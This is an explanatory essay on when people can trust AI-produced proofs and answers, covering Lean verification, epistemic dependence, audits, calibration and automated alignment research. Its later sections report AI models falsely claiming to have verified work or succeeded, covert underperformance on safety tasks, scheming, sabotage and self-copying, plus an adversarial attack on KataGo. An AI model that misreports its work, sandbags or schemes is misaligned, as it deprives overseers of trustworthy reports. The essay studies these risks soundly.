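Mathematicians can use a certified theorem without understanding its proof. For example, many have worked out what would follow if the Riemann Hypothesis were true. If a machine-checked proof of the hypothesis were found, every correct result of the form "if the Riemann Hypothesis is true, then X" would establish X, even if no one could read the proof.

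But most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis and hoped that a proof would bring new ideas. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes Terence Tao, who said before the announcement that mathematicians value such problems because solving them probably requires new mathematics or an unexpected connection between two fields. It reports that the proof is so long and rough that nobody can yet say whether it contains new ideas.

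Mint (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he released the proof before he had "mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), early reviewers believe that a core idea is to carry methods from the Weil conjectures over to the whole numbers. The Weil conjectures include a counterpart of the Riemann Hypothesis for finite number systems, which mathematicians proved decades ago. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has released a draft explanation, but as of December 2026 no journal had published a complete account that people can read. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard was "super excited" by the result but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI, and noted that nobody fully understands the proof.

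The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication in a recognised outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute's president, Martin Bridson, called the announcement historic but said that the rules date from "a pre-AI era". The institute has not decided whether to award the prize to Alpöge, but given these rules, its hesitation is not evidence of an error in the proof.

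Buzzard is less troubled by proofs that nobody understands as a whole. He points out in Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* that some papers have 20 authors who each understand only their own part. The Riemann proof seems to go further, since it may have parts that nobody understands.

Checking a proof can also help people understand it. In 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked the Lean community to check one of his theorems, which he had doubts about. According to a presentation by the Lean FRO (2026), which develops Lean, the team verified and even simplified the proof without fully understanding it, using Lean as a guide. The Fermat project is the reverse of the Riemann case, because mathematicians had understood a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem since the 1990s. Buzzard could therefore say that we learn nothing about mathematics from the formal version.

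People can overlook what a certified proof implies. Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу*, citing New Scientist, reports that Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University was among several researchers who noticed that an OpenAI proof settles both the problem the model was given and a harder one about the limits of logic circuits.

### A correct proof in Lean, a wrong proof on paper

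Alpöge released hardly any written argument with his Lean code. AI companies more often publish a paper together with Lean code, which invites readers to conclude that the kernel has approved the paper. This depends on *autoformalisation*, the translation by an AI system of ordinary mathematical text into a language a proof checker can read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, show how the conclusion can fail. One of their examples is the claim that

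p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is at least 0 whenever x ≥ −1

They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof, which factorises the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claims that both factors are at least 0. At x = 0 the polynomial equals 1, but the product is −1. Even with the right factorisation elsewhere in the argument, x − 1 would be negative for every x below 1. The correct factorisation is

p(x) = (x + 1)(x − 1)²

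The claim is true because x + 1 is at least 0 when x ≥ −1 and a square is never negative. Bastounis and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write the faulty argument as a Lean proof that compiles. ChatGPT returned a valid proof that used the correct factorisation, so Lean certified the theorem even though the written argument was still wrong.

This is the expected result of the usual procedure, in which the AI system starts with a formal statement and a written proof and revises its Lean version until the kernel accepts it. The kernel checks whether the Lean version proves the statement, not whether it follows the written argument. If the written argument is wrong, the system can succeed only by departing from it. The Lean proof may also differ from a correct written proof, as happened in another example.

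Bastounis and colleagues found such differences in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that a smooth flow can break down in finite time, with a long paper and Lean code. One estimate in the paper concerns an equation whose solution depends on an input function F. According to the paper, bounds on F and its first m + 4 derivatives are enough to bound the solution and its first m derivatives. The closest results in the Lean code are weaker because they require bounds on the first m + 5 derivatives of F. They are also proved differently, using a sum over all pairs of whole numbers k whose terms shrink like 1/|k|⁴, where the paper uses one whose terms shrink like 1/|k|³.

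In a second example, about the fluid's pressure, the bound in the Lean code contains an extra quantity that measures how sharply the difference between two flows varies in space, and the argument for the bound uses different tools. Bastounis and colleagues also had GPT-6 Astra look for discrepancies, but to confirm them they had to compare the paper with the code by hand, which was slow.

They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they don't claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong, but they argue that it still needs ordinary peer review. Anyone who only wants to know whether such a breakdown can happen can ignore the discrepancies, since the Lean proof doesn't use the stronger estimate. But a mathematician who wants to use that estimate in other work has no formal guarantee that it holds.

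OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. That would explain the differences, but by saying so OpenAI also concedes that the Lean code does not check the paper's argument. In its description of the code, OpenAI promises formal versions of the paper's "results", which is weaker than claiming that the code follows every argument. Hansen himself believes the code accurately reflects a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* reports that it passed checkers built by members of the Lean community. The same article notes a separate dispute, which no kernel can settle, about whether the theorem answers the original prize question.

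Translating the Lean proof back into English does not remove the problem, because someone would have to check that translation too. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is in general harder than the halting problem (predicting whether any given program will ever stop), which no computer can solve in every case. But their argument is about all possible texts, and experts can still compare a particular paper with its code, as Bastounis and colleagues did, just as programmers routinely show that particular programs stop.

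### Hundreds of papers and a secret proof

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. Information Age (2026) reports that OpenAI soon retracted three because of an elementary error and amended several others whose results did not hold. Buzzard says the error was a wrong sign and that none of the three came with Lean code. A kernel reliably catches sign errors in calculations that a tired referee may miss.

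OpenAI said that it had formalised about 300 of the main results. By Buzzard's count in November, 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, but in around 38 cases the code did not state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that has been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. Buzzard had no particular reason to expect the other code to fail, but nobody had yet checked all of it systematically.

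Many of the remaining manuscripts rely on human readers, and some are barely readable. Melissa Lee, who wrote the Information Age article, describes a senior colleague who tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it straight in the bin. With formal code, such a reader could at least tell whether the paper was worth trying to understand.

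OpenAI's next major result came on 26 October, when it announced that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. Another of the million-dollar problems asks for a proof that the theory exists and has a property called a mass gap. OpenAI left the 1,147-page proof with a committee of five physicists, who wanted to be convinced it was correct before they released it. OpenAI at first released neither paper nor code, so outsiders could not yet judge the claim.

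In November the committee published the Lean code and an assessment but kept the 1,147 pages secret. The mathematician Peter Woit, a fierce critic of the announcement, objects to the theorem rather than its proof. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he writes that the code establishes only "weak existence". A proof of weak existence shows that a sequence of approximations must have some limit, but not that the limit has the properties physicists need. The official description of the prize problem excludes weak existence unless the solver also establishes such properties. If Woit is right, OpenAI misleadingly presented the result as part of the prize problem, even if every line of the code is valid. A reader can check his claim by comparing the theorem in the code with the description of the problem, without following the proof. Woit also reports that within hours of the release, other groups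 were using AI agents to write explanations of the code.

### Software and other subjects

Formal verification also works for software, if someone can state precisely what a program should do. In a talk at the University of Washington, de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, presented a case in which a general-purpose AI system rewrote the compression program zlib in Lean and proved this theorem for any data smaller than one gigabyte and every compression level:

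decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

The proof covers every file, not just those in a test suite. But even this theorem leaves out part of what users want. Two programs that return their input unchanged would also satisfy the equation without saving any space. Someone has to notice the omission and add a requirement about size, speed or the file format.

Engineers use similar methods to check chip designs, and researchers in France have used them to find bugs in software that calculates family benefits, according to Mehta in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*. Amazon uses a Lean library of verified programs that protect personal data in statistics. De Moura says in the Superinteressante article that proving a program correct used to cost ten times as much as building it, so it was worthwhile only in critical areas such as cryptography. If AI systems write the proofs,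 cost may no longer be the main obstacle, and more of the work will be deciding what to prove.

Most subjects lack a precise statement to prove. The law sets the rules for family benefits, so a programmer can write them as a formal requirement, although even laws can be ambiguous. Nobody has a comparable definition of a good research plan or a good medical treatment.

A formal proof also cannot supply facts about the world. An engineer could prove that a bridge design will carry a certain load if the steel has a certain strength, but would have to measure the steel to find out how strong it is. If a finance ministry asked an AI system for a formal proof that a tax cut will raise employment, the proof would have to start from assumptions about how employers and workers respond to taxes, and economists disagree about those assumptions.

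## When is it reasonable to act on an answer that no one can check?

A finance ministry has to decide whether to cut taxes without proof of what the cut will do, and a doctor has to choose a treatment before anyone knows how it will turn out. People making such decisions have long relied on others who know more than they do. Philosophers have worked out in some detail when it is reasonable to trust human experts, but only part of their work applies to AI systems.

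### Trusting people who know more

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburettor. He could look into any one of them, but not all of them. He argues that it is rational to believe a claim if you have good reasons to think someone else has good reasons for it, even if you could not understand those reasons. People who insisted on judging everything for themselves would end up with cruder and less tested beliefs.

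Trust of this kind adds nothing to the case for the claim. A study doesn't get stronger when a patient learns that the doctor has read it. Hardwig concludes that a chain of trust has to end with a person or group that has the evidence. He describes a physics paper with 99 authors, who searched more than two million pictures for traces of short-lived particles and found 47 events. Nobody could have done the work alone, and many of the authors would not know how the team had arrived at a given number. Hardwig says that either a person can know something without having the evidence, or the knowledge belongs to the group.

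If an AI system did the work, perhaps nobody in the group has the evidence. Hardwig's view still helps a little, since he counts people as experts because of their sustained inquiry, and outsiders can often find out whether that inquiry took place. But an AI system's account of its own work can be false. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that it had verified an equation it had never computed.

Hardwig also says laypeople may reject an expert's opinion if they suspect the expert of bias, dishonesty or covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter less among physicists, because other physicists can test the argument and will find out if it is wrong. A system that is better than every human at some task has no human peers to test its answers, so its users depend more on evidence that it is honest.

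### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

*Experts* (Goldman, 2001) lists five kinds of evidence a novice could use to decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge them, signs of bias, and track records.

Novices can sometimes follow an argument and see that it is right, but more often they can only judge how the experts argue. If one expert answers every objection and the other never does, Goldman thinks the novice has some reason to believe the first knows more. He is warier of speed and polish, since a well-coached witness can have both. Language models are fast and polished on almost any subject, and training on human ratings can make their wrong answers more convincing. The way a model argues is therefore poor evidence that it is right, though its arguments are useful wherever the reader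 can check the steps.

Agreement counts only to the extent that the experts are independent. Suppose an expert endorses 80 per cent of true claims and 20 per cent of false ones. Someone who starts with even odds should then be 80 per cent sure of a claim that this expert endorses, which is odds of 4 to 1. If a second expert agrees, the novice should multiply the odds by

P(second agrees, given that the first endorses the claim and it is true) / P(second agrees, given that the first endorses the claim and it is false)

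For an independent expert of the same quality, the ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the odds rise to 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. For a disciple who repeats whatever a guru says, the ratio is 1/1 and the odds don't change. Goldman shows that someone who goes along with the first expert only 80 per cent of the time also adds no evidence if that rate is the same whether the claim is true or false.

Agreement among ten copies of one model adds little evidence, because the copies tend to make the same mistakes. Models from different companies are better checks on each other, but they still share many mistakes. Suppose a user is 80 per cent confident in one model's answer, and a second model agrees 95 per cent of the time when the first is right and 60 per cent of the time when it is wrong. The second model's agreement should then raise the user's confidence to only about 86 per cent. On a yes-or-no question,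 agreement from an independent model that is also right 80 per cent of the time would raise it to 94 per cent.

For an AI system, test scores take the place of credentials. A medical degree means that examiners who knew the subject were satisfied, and people who can pass the examinations have usually learned much that was not tested. A model's scores are much weaker evidence of knowledge beyond the test. Goldman also suggests that people trained by a proven expert probably share the expertise, but a new version of a proven model may have new faults. GPT-5.5, for example, falsely claimed success on an impossible task more often than GPT-5.4.

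As evidence of bias, Goldman cites research finding that 38 per cent of nonprofit-sponsored studies of new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. It is still worth asking who trained an AI system and what the training rewarded. A novice who knows who pays a witness can reasonably guess what the witness might want, but nobody can infer a model's aims from its developer's finances.

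Goldman's best source of evidence about an expert is the expert's track record, which is also the source that applies best to machines. His example is a prediction of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Hardly anyone can tell today whether it will happen, but anyone in Santa Fe that day will be able to. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must know something, even if the novice never learns what. Luck is an unlikely explanation when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor picks one medicine from thousands and the patient recovers.

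Goldman admits that a juror can't collect the witnesses' track records. AI systems have an advantage over people in this respect, because a tester can give a model thousands of questions in a day, and users can then run exactly the same model. But somebody still has to find questions whose answers will become known.

### A reliable process that nobody can follow

Computer simulations raised a similar problem before language models did. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, call a process opaque to a person who cannot access and survey all the steps that justify its result. Most simulations have far too many steps for any human to survey. They argue for *computational reliabilism*, the view that people have good grounds to believe a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it produces true results most of the time. In an example they borrow from Goldman,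 a good espresso from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next cup will be good too, which isn't so if a bad machine made the first one by luck.

Durán and Formanek build on an older philosophical theory that requires only that a process be reliable, whether or not anyone has reason to think it is. That doesn't help someone decide whether to trust a program, so Durán and Formanek require users to have reasons to think it reliable, and they name four sources of such reasons.

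Durán and Formanek describe four grounds for trusting a computer simulation. One is verification and validation, which means checking that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements. Another is robustness, which means that differently built models give the same result. They discuss two simulations of an epidemic, one that represents individual Italians and one that divides the population into a grid of cells. A result that both produce is less likely to come from a quirk of either. The other two grounds are the history of successes and failures and the judgement of experts, the last of which they consider weak on its own.

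Several of these kinds of evidence are hard to get for a language model. A model that gives economic advice isn't meant to solve a specific set of equations, so there is nothing to verify it against. Comparing models doesn't reveal the mistakes they share, and experts may not be able to judge the answers. Validation and history remain, but both require cases where the correct answer became known.

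Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends computational reliabilism to machine learning and describes several types of evidence that an algorithm is reliable. Critics doubt that evidence from outside the system is enough. Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, argues that an artefact's reliability also depends on features of the artefact itself, and that opacity creates a particular problem with errors. The problem with errors arises under any theory, because a user who doesn't know why a system fails can't tell whether it will fail in the next case.

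In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) object that reliability belongs to the person and the machine together. They describe a robot that helps police officers explore a suspected bomb laboratory. Its screen might show "door, 100%". An inexperienced officer may take this to mean that the object is certainly a door, while an engineer who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The same output can therefore lead to reliable beliefs in one person and unreliable ones in another.

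### Judging the work and judging its source

You can check whether a string theory textbook is accurate by reading it and trying to follow the physics, or by looking into the authors' reputations and how the publisher reviewed the book. *Can we safely automate alignment research* calls the first *output-focused evaluation* and the second *process-focused evaluation*, and notes that most real judgements mix the two.

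In one of the essay's examples, a detective believes Bob's alibi because the story is detailed and consistent. This judgement also depends on the belief that Bob couldn't invent such a story. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same details would prove very little. Similarly, a manager's review may catch an employee's honest programming mistakes but not bugs that the employee has hidden on purpose. The review is good enough only if the manager also has reason to think that the employee isn't trying to hide any.

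When people cannot judge an answer, they have to rely on what they know about the system that produced it. In practice, this means predicting how a system that does well on tasks they can check will behave on tasks they can't. The essay suggests practicing this kind of prediction with physics problems of increasing difficulty. If people can grade levels 1 and 2 but not level 3, they can train a model on level 1 and see how well it does on level 2. Success would be some evidence about how a model would do on level 3. That evidence would be weak if the model were deliberately misleading its testers, since such a model could behave well wherever people can check.

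### What a clean audit shows

Suppose that auditors pick 300 of a system's answers at random, establish the truth about each by some expensive method, and find no errors. The formula that gave an upper limit on a model's success rate after a run of failures also gives one on its error rate after a run of correct answers:

1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If an audit of 300 randomly chosen answers finds no errors, the error rate is below about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. If the rate were higher, fewer than one such audit in twenty would find no errors. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after n checks without an error is 3/n. A single error among the 300 would raise the upper limit to about 1.6 per cent.

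The limit also depends on how many errors the auditors notice. If they notice only half, an audit of 300 scans that finds no errors shows only that the error rate is below about 2 per cent. A useless program can also have a low error rate. If one scan in 500 shows a cancer, a program that calls every scan healthy is right 99.8 per cent of the time and has a 55 per cent chance of making no errors in an audit of 300 scans. Auditors therefore need to check enough scans that do show cancer.

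Above all, the result applies only to answers of the kind that the auditors sampled. Suppose that 80 per cent of the questions are easy and the system is wrong on 0.1 per cent of them, while the other 20 per cent are hard and it is wrong on 30 per cent of those. Auditors who can establish the truth only for easy questions will probably find nothing, since 300 easy answers are all correct about 74 per cent of the time. Yet the overall error rate is

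0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.3 ≈ 6 per cent

The auditors know only that at most 1 per cent of the easy answers are wrong. Every hard answer could still be wrong, so the overall error rate could be almost 21 per cent. Checking another 3,000 easy answers would barely change that figure.

### Proteins and Go

Protein-structure prediction shows how good a track record can be. A protein is a chain that folds into a particular shape, and measuring the shape can take a laboratory months or years. Every two years since 1994, the organisers of a contest called CASP have collected proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published. Teams submit predictions before the measurements are released, so they cannot tune their programs to the answers. Assessors then compare the predictions with the measurements.

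In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, reached a median score of about 92 out of 100 in this contest, far ahead of the other entrants. Nobody could follow how its network arrived at a shape. But the program gave a confidence score for each building block of the protein, so biologists could see which parts of a prediction to rely on.

Later work found limits that the early record did not reveal. Devlina Chakravarty and Lauren Porter ran AlphaFold 2 on 98 proteins that can switch between two shapes. In 94 per cent of cases it captured one shape and missed the other, often with moderate or high confidence. The early record was sound, but most of it concerned proteins with one stable shape. In 2023, Thomas Terwilliger and others compared predictions directly with laboratory data and found that even some very confident ones were wrong in places. They advised biologists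 to treat predictions as hypotheses.

Go programs had a track record at least as good. By 2022 the freely available program KataGo was far stronger than any human player. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and others then trained a second program solely to beat it. This attacker won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, although amateurs could beat the attacker. It won because KataGo rates certain ring-shaped groups of stones as safe until it is too late to save them. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the strategy and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

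In 2024 Tom Tseng and others tested three defences, including a different type of network and training on the attack itself. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same idea.

Hundreds of wins against ordinary opponents were weak evidence of how the system would perform against an opponent looking for a weakness. Past accuracy is a better guide for AlphaFold, because proteins do not adapt to exploit its errors. Users can create the same problem unintentionally. If a ministry asks a model to rate 10,000 policies and adopts the highest-rated one, it is quite likely to pick a policy that the model has overrated, even if the model rates most of the others accurately.

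### When the odds are good enough

How reliable an answer has to be depends on what happens if it is wrong. Schmidt and Blatt criticise computational reliabilism for not saying how often a process must be right to count as reliable, and they argue that the threshold should depend on the moral stakes. The simplest version of this idea comes from decision theory. Suppose that acting on an answer brings a gain B if it is right and a loss L if it is wrong, and that not acting brings neither. If p is the probability that the answer is right, acting is better on average when

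p × B > (1 − p) × L, that is, when p > L / (B + L)

If the possible loss is 99 times the possible gain, p must exceed 99/100. The table also shows how many clean random checks it takes to put the error rate below the limit with 95 per cent confidence:

| Loss compared with gain | Act if the answer is more likely to be right than | Clean checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 5 |
| 9 times | 90% | 29 |
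| 99 times | 99% | 299 |
| 999 times | 99.9% | 2,995 |

The last column is cautious because it uses the highest error rate that is still plausible after the checks. Someone who began by considering every error rate equally likely would, after 300 checks with no errors, put the chance that the next answer is right at 301/302, or 99.7 per cent. If the loss from a wrong answer is a million times the gain from a right one, both methods require about a million error-free checks or more, which isn't feasible for most tasks.

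Reducing the possible loss is often easier than raising the probability that the answer is right. A hospital can try a new treatment on a few closely watched patients, and a ministry can test a tax in one region first. If this cuts the possible loss from 99 times the gain to four times, an answer that is 80 per cent likely to be right is good enough. The rule also assumes that not acting does no harm. A patient who will die without treatment has much less to lose, so a doctor can reasonably act on weaker evidence.

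### Knowing when to decline

A system is *calibrated* if it is right 90 per cent of the time when it states a confidence of 90 per cent, and likewise at every other level. Users of a calibrated system can apply the rule to each answer separately and ignore the answers that fall short. Take 1,000 answers from a calibrated system, where each right answer gains one unit and each wrong one loses 99:

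| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Result of acting on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 600 | 597 | 3 | +300 |
| 90% | 300 | 270 | 30 | −2,700 |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 40 | −3,900 |

Acting on every answer loses 6,300 units, while acting only on the most confident answers gains 300. A system that is right 92.7 per cent of the time overall can therefore be useful for decisions that require 99 per cent accuracy, provided that the system or its users *abstain* on the less confident answers.

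The benefit depends on small differences at the top of the confidence scale. If answers given with 99.5 per cent confidence were right only 98 per cent of the time, acting on them would lose 600 units. Auditors could detect this if they could check 300 of these answers, which would contain about six errors instead of one or two. On questions that nobody can check, users have to assume that the calibration carries over from questions that can be checked. The switching proteins show that it may not, and so do the methods that gave confident verdicts on political claims with no factual answer.

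Calibration alone is not enough. A model that is right on 70 per cent of questions and always states 70 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help users tell which answers are more likely to be right.

Training can discourage models from abstaining. If a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, guessing never lowers the score. To get a model to answer only when it is more than 99 per cent sure, a developer would have to deduct 99 points for each wrong answer. This scoring applies the same rule as deciding whether to act on an answer.

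### Following advice too much and too little

People over-rely on an AI system when they accept its wrong answers and under-rely on it when they reject its right ones. Schmidt and Blatt cite Steyvers and Kumar (2024), who trace both errors to users' incomplete or distorted ideas of how the systems work.

In experiments that Mark Steyvers and others published in 2025, people read language models' answers with explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Their estimates tended to be too high. Longer explanations made people more confident, even though the answers that came with them were no more accurate. The estimates improved when the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect how confident the model actually was.

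Trials with doctors have found both kinds of error, relying on AI too little and relying on it too much. In one that Ethan Goh and others published in 2024, 50 doctors worked on written cases with or without GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors with access probably used it too little. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and others, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had been trained to use AI received advice from a newer model. Half of them got advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Their accuracy was about 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the doctors given error-free advice.

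Neither more trust nor less would fix this in general. What people need is to trust the right answers more than the wrong ones. In the study by Shi and colleagues, raters who saw a model's suggestions were 7.3 points more accurate where the model was right and 16.1 points less accurate where it was wrong. If the suggestions caused these differences, they help overall only when

7.3 × p > 16.1 × (1 − p)

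which means that the model must be right at least 69 per cent of the time. The model in that study was right on about 65 per cent of the items. On tasks that nobody can check, users would not know which side of the line they were on.

Ordinary users can't run audits or measure calibration, so Schmidt and Blatt think most of them will have to rely on certification by institutions that can. Testing the software alone would not be enough, because reliability also depends on the user. For the police robot, a certifier would have to watch officers with ordinary training use it in rooms whose contents the certifier already knows, and count how often the officers end up believing something false.

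## Can people rely on safety research and safety assessments produced by AI?

Certification gets harder when the certifiers depend on AI. AI companies already use AI agents for alignment research, and Anthropic wants to automate more of it so that safety research keeps pace as AI begins to build itself, according to its *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026). The announcement also calls it "enormously challenging" to measure whether such research succeeds.

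Bowkis and colleagues describe a possible future in which one generation of AI agents studies how to make the next generation safe. The results go into an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate, based on many pieces of evidence, of how likely the new system is to be safe. If the estimate is high enough, the company deploys the new agents, which then help to assess their successors. A company that wrongly approves a dangerous system may find out only after the system has done serious harm. Small risks also add up over generations. If each assessment has an independent 2 per cent chance of wrongly approving a dangerous system, the chance of at least one such mistake in ten generations is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent.

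One form of assessment is the *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the British nuclear industry was the first to use safety cases formally, in 1965. The definition quoted in that paper also requires the argument to be comprehensible, so an AI-written assessment that no person could follow would not qualify, even if its conclusion were correct.

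### Starting with research that experiments can test

Joe Carlsmith is cautiously hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) that we can. He worries that AI will speed up the development of more capable AI while safety research still depends on slow and scarce humans, who would then run out of time. He therefore wants AI that can safely do every kind of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that building such AI is no harder than building a safe superintelligence, so people who could build a safe superintelligence without AI's help could also build a safe AI researcher of this kind.

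Carlsmith's case depends on how people evaluate different kinds of research. The easiest to evaluate is what he calls "number-go-up" research, which aims to improve a clear measurement, such as how often a model cheats. In "normal science", such as biology, people have to ask vaguer questions, like whether an interpretation fits the rest of the data. But they can run more experiments or check the mathematics, and Carlsmith thinks they have a good record of getting the answers right. In "conceptual research", such as philosophy or speculation about the distant future, people can only think and argue, and they often keep disagreeing.

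This classification depends on how people can check a result, not on how much imagination it took to produce. Einstein's theory of relativity changed the basic concepts of physics, but Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research because physicists could test its predictions. He considers much of today's alignment research normal science, with some advantages over biology, because researchers can look inside a model, change its internals and repeat experiments at computer speed.

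Carlsmith would automate this empirical research first and then use it to find better ways of evaluating conceptual research. For example, developers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data and test whether physicists from other fields, who can't judge string theory themselves, can reproduce those results with the model's help. They could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see which kinds of AI assistance help readers find them. They could train a model only on data up to a certain date and compare its forecasts with what happened next. They could even build a simulated society, ask for policy advice and run the simulation to see how the advice turns out.

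Evaluation methods that pass many such tests would deserve some trust on questions without known answers. Carlsmith admits that the tests are hardest to run in the fields most similar to conceptual alignment research, because the right answers there are harder to find.

He also admits that a safety case is partly conceptual work, since somebody has to combine very different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. He hopes people can do this without major new ideas or much AI help. But he takes the possibility of error seriously, because developers can try again if a mistake ruins an attempt to build a more capable model but may not get another chance after a mistake in a safety case.

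### If the models are scheming

The discussion so far assumes that the AI is not working against its users. A model is *scheming* if it covertly pursues its own aims. If a model were scheming, success in other sciences would be less reassuring, because the model could do honest work in biology and sabotage only safety research. Reviewers would also need higher standards, because a saboteur can choose an error that is likely to survive later checks as well. Carlsmith points out that people's good record in evaluating science comes from fields that have faced little deliberate sabotage.

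Even perfect reviewers could not stop a scheming model from withholding its best ideas, the sandbagging described earlier. The blogger thezvi reports in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that OpenAI found Astra met about 10 per cent of the hidden grading criteria on coding tasks presented as safety research and about 16 per cent on matching tasks presented as capabilities research. There is no evidence that Astra underperformed on the safety tasks strategically. A scheming model might also try to manipulate staff or copy itself to computers outside the company's control.

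Carlsmith sees three ways to automate safety research despite this risk. First, the models may not scheme. In 2025 he thought that the models of the time very probably did not, and he argues that a model can do useful research without having long-term aims or knowing much about its own situation. Second, if models do scheme, developers may be able to detect it and train it away. Third, as a last resort, developers could use scheming models for work that people can check very thoroughly, while blocking other ways the models could do harm.

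Carlsmith finds this last option frightening and would use it only to get the research needed to rule out scheming in later models. It would also cover only some of the research. A scheming model can fake the evidence about its motives, so people would have to judge the research itself, and they can judge an experiment or a proof much better than a philosophical argument.

### Errors that nobody intended

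Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI agents could lead a company to release a dangerous system even without scheming. They worry mainly that the company will wrongly believe it has found a solution. They are less worried that the agents will fail to find one, because people would know about that failure.

The first difficulty is that nobody can safely test a powerful model by giving it a chance to cause a disaster. Researchers instead run honesty tests, study weaker models or examine a model's internal activity, and someone then has to judge what the results imply about the powerful model. Even seemingly routine work requires judgement. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up a realistic situation and how to interpret what the model did.

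This is a problem for Carlsmith's plan, because a study can be empirical and free of technical mistakes and still lead to the wrong conclusion about safety. Carlsmith would answer that further experiments can test the interpretation. Bowkis and colleagues agree that physicists have corrected errors this way, but say the method has worked less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. In alignment, researchers might discover the error only by releasing the system.

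People make errors of judgement too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect that AI errors will be harder to find. Training on human approval tends to leave the errors that reviewers miss, and agents may produce more work than people can review carefully. Agents may also make unfamiliar kinds of mistakes. For example, models can recognise who wrote a text from very subtle clues, so small features of an agent's writing could reveal to a model that it is being tested, and no human reviewer would think to check for them. Some future solutions may also rely on concepts that people don't have.

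Letting agents design the measurements as well as the methods creates another risk. People now usually decide how to score alignment research, as Burns and colleagues did when they defined a score for the share of a performance gap that a method recovers. If an agent invents a flawed score and other agents spend months raising it, the flaw will affect all their results.

Carlsmith argues that people would have to judge an AI system's alignment work more strictly than a colleague's, because they usually have better evidence that the colleague is trying to get the right answer. Carlsmith sees this as a gap in the reply that people would also need to be able to recognise a good solution to solve the alignment problem on their own.

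### Five studies with one assumption

A safety assessment can also go wrong even when every study in it is careful and honest about its uncertainty. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new agent is not scheming. If all ten assume the same theory of what drives an agent's behaviour, an error in that theory could undermine all of them.

A smaller example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose five studies support the claim that a model is safe, and any one of them would be enough if it were sound. Each has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is

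0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001

or one in 100,000. But if all five rest on one assumption that fails 5 per cent of the time, the chance that all five are wrong is at least 5 per cent, which is 5,000 times higher.

| Evidence | Chance that every study is wrong |
|---|---|
| Five independent studies | 1 in 100,000 |
| Five studies that share the assumption | About 1 in 20 |
| A hundred studies that share the assumption | About 1 in 20 |
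| Five studies that share it and one independent study that does not | About 1 in 200 |

The sixth study in the last row is wrong 10 per cent of the time, like the others, but it helps because it can be right when the assumption fails.

Readers who distrust AI-written research can give each study less weight and still underestimate the chance that all the studies are wrong, if they treat the studies as independent. If they gave each of the five only a 50 per cent chance of being right, they would put the chance that all are wrong at 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. That is lower than the real figure, even though they greatly underestimated each study's chance of being right.

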